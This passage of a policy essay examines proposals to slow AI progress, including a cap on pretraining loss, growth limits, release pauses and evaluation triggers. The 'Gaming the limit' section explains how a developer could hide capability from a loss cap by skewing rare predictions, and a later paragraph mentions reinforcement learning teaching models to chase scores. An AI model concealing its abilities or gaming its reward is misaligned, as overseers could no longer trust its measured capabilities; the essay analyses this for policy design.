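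This problem is fairly easy to solve. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, suggest that an outside body keep a shared test set. That body could also calculate loss per character instead of per token. Mowshowitz thinks the numbers would be useful even without a common scale, because people could still follow the trend within each company.

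### Gaming the limit

Larsen and colleagues worry more about gaming. They give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing that letter, so its loss is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable.

A developer could also evade the limit more subtly, because loss is an average and a single very bad prediction can raise it a great deal. Suppose a model's true loss is .70, and its developer trains it to give one harmless token in every thousand a probability so low that it adds 100 to the loss on that token. The average rises by .10, to .80, and the model appears to be well short of the limit. A regulator who received only the average would miss the change, though it would be obvious to anyone who looked at the loss token by token.

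Auditors could read the training code and data, and give the model some extra training to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. But Larsen and colleagues also describe cases where it's unclear what counts as gaming. A company might have good reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at once or to change its tokenizer. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan's post suggests that regulatory scrutiny might deter gaming, and proposes using both independent testers and evaluators who work inside the companies.

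### The push towards reinforcement learning

A cap on pretraining loss still allows later training. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much difference this makes. He measured the loss of the pretrained models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models released over 18 months, correcting for tokenizers, then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. That is 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%.

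Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies. He is unsure that it does, and the figure could be wrong in either direction. Under a cap, companies would move researchers and computing power from pretraining to later training, which could then improve models faster than it did in his data. But later training may also get harder when the pretrained models stop improving. With only nineteen models, it is also hard to separate the effect of loss from that of time, since newer models tend to have lower loss.

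The experiment partly addresses the concern that OpenAI's curve only reflects newer models' extra training on code. Ivanov measured loss on code, web text and miscellaneous data, all written after the models' training cutoffs, and got similar results on all three.

Kaplan objects that a cap is incomplete, and also that it would lead companies to scale up reinforcement learning to make up for weaker pretraining, which he says "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning can teach a model to earn high scores instead of doing what its developers intended. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also mentions reinforcement learning's alignment problems.

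Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build even stronger systems despite the cap. They treat this as a reason to add more limits rather than reject the first one. That reply is persuasive if slower pretraining leaves less progress overall. It doesn't fully answer Kaplan, because a model that reached the same ability with more reinforcement learning might be harder to trust. Developers could investigate this by comparing models with similar capabilities but different mixtures of training.

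### Stored-up progress

Under a cap, a company can also keep finding better ways to train models without applying those methods at full scale. Larsen and colleagues call the accumulated ideas an overhang. If the cap ends or a company breaks it, a company could apply all its ideas at once and return to something close to the original trend. Someone could also steal the ideas while the cap is in force.

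A cap meant to prevent sudden jumps could therefore cause one. Suppose a dangerous ability is six months away and companies accept a cap for a year. If they catch up immediately afterwards, the cap delays the ability by six months, but they then go from below the dangerous level to six months' progress beyond it in one step. If gw is right that OpenAI's delayed pretraining work arrived all at once, the recent fall in its loss is a small example of the same catch-up without a cap.

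Larsen and colleagues answer that an overhang makes a cap harmful only if the faster progress later does more damage than the delay prevents. Companies could also lift the limit gradually or never lift it. They add that nearly every way of slowing AI has the same problem. For example, companies that move computing power away from research can move it back. Larsen and colleagues would still much prefer a cap that also restricted research on pretraining methods, though that would be harder to verify than a loss score.

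They think companies should adopt even the simple version, with a reasonable third party to judge compliance. They expect people to notice the worst gaming, and they think an imperfect standard would give everyone something to amend. Mowshowitz also quotes a METR staff member who considers perplexity a much better basis for limits than computing power alone, since so much recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently. Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on loss would catch the part of that progress that improves pretraining.

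The case for a cap is strongest for a short, jointly agreed pause that ends at a known milestone, because little progress can accumulate and companies have less time to shift towards reinforcement learning. The case is weaker for a permanent limit that companies apply to themselves.

### Limits on speed

Some proposals would restrict the pace of progress directly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems without people. Anthropic, which Amodei leads, has planned a January 2027 policy framework on the pace of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow,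 according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

Unlike a limit on the level, a limit on growth needs a scale with meaningful intervals. Suppose a law barred any company's best model from gaining more than .10 per release on skill A. All five invented models would comply. If the law used successes per failure instead, M5's gain would be three times M4's, although the models and the tests are the same. A limit based on METR's time horizons would likewise depend on whether the law defined growth in minutes or in doublings.

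The choice of index would also cause legal problems. Because Epoch AI keeps refitting its index, a company could comply in March and violate the threshold in April without changing its model. To prevent this, regulators would have to freeze a version of the index, which would saturate within a few years.

Regulators could avoid most of this by choosing a series of increasingly demanding tasks and requiring a minimum time and a safety review between each task and the next. For example, a company's models could not complete the second task until six months after the first. Regulators would still have to judge how much progress is too much when they space the tasks. But people could debate that judgement in terms of what models can do, such as attacking a small company or a well-defended one, instead of hiding it in the choice of a curve.

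Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. These figures describe the causes of fast progress rather than its results, so they could give earlier warning than benchmark scores. They don't measure how dangerous a model is, but they could show that a company has lost track of what its agents are doing, which is a reason to slow down regardless of benchmark scores.

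Stopping a release is simpler to define than slowing research. On 30 November 2026, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused general releases of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This reduces the risk from outside users but does much less about the risks that a threshold for AI research is meant to address, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

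### Comparing the designs

The invented models can be used to compare three triggers: a rise of .15 in the composite, a rise of .15 in any single skill, and a chance above .10 of completing the whole attack. Each case starts with a full test of M3.

| What happens next | Composite | Any skill | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| D jumps, as at M4 | No (.12) | Yes (.55) | Yes (.24) |
| D jumps, but A has always been .05 | No (.09) | Yes (.55) | No (.01) |
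| A new tool completes stage D for M3 70% of the time | No (0) | No (0) | Yes (.15) |
| All four skills rise by .20 | Yes (.20) | Yes (.20) | Yes (.18) |

A single composite score is the weakest basis for a threshold because it misses jumps in one narrow ability and jumps caused by a new tool. It works when all abilities improve together, and it may be the only warning of an ability that nobody has listed as a concern. It is also unsuitable for the final decision about safeguards, because evaluators can't tell from the score which harm has become possible.

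Separate thresholds for narrow skills catch the jump in D. They are also triggered when weakness in another skill still blocks the attack, and they miss the new tool because the model's own skills haven't changed.

The model of the whole attack gives the best answer in every row, but only because the table supplies facts that evaluators rarely have: the stages, the success rate at each one, and how the stages depend on one another. Without the last of these, evaluators could only place M3's chance of success between zero and .15, a range that includes the cutoff of .10. They would also need to anticipate the attacker's route, because the calculation would be irrelevant if an attacker found a way to skip stage D.

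Most existing policies come closest to a fourth design, with a broad trigger for testing and narrow thresholds for decisions. The division makes sense because a needless test wastes money, while a wrong decision about safeguards can do far more harm. But the retest example shows that the trigger can't be a composite alone. A better version would start a full test when any of these happens: the composite rises substantially, a second run confirms a large gain in a skill on a short list, six months pass, or a new tool appears that could complete a difficult stage. Each signal covers a case that the others miss, so requiring only one is safer than averaging them.

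The full test would then measure complete attacks where possible, with realistic numbers of attempts and realistic help. Where that isn't possible, as with most work on pathogens, evaluators could combine tests of the separate stages with a written model of the route, and report the range of results that the model's assumptions allow. A developer should need new safeguards if a plausible part of that range lies above the threshold, even if the central estimate lies below it. Under that rule, Anthropic's estimate of just under 2 would have counted as crossing the threshold in August.

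This would lead to more full tests than a single composite does, and some would find nothing. It would also require developers to write down their cutoffs before they see the next model's scores. Outside evaluators can't check whether a gain was "material" until someone defines the term, for example as a .15 rise in a skill's score.
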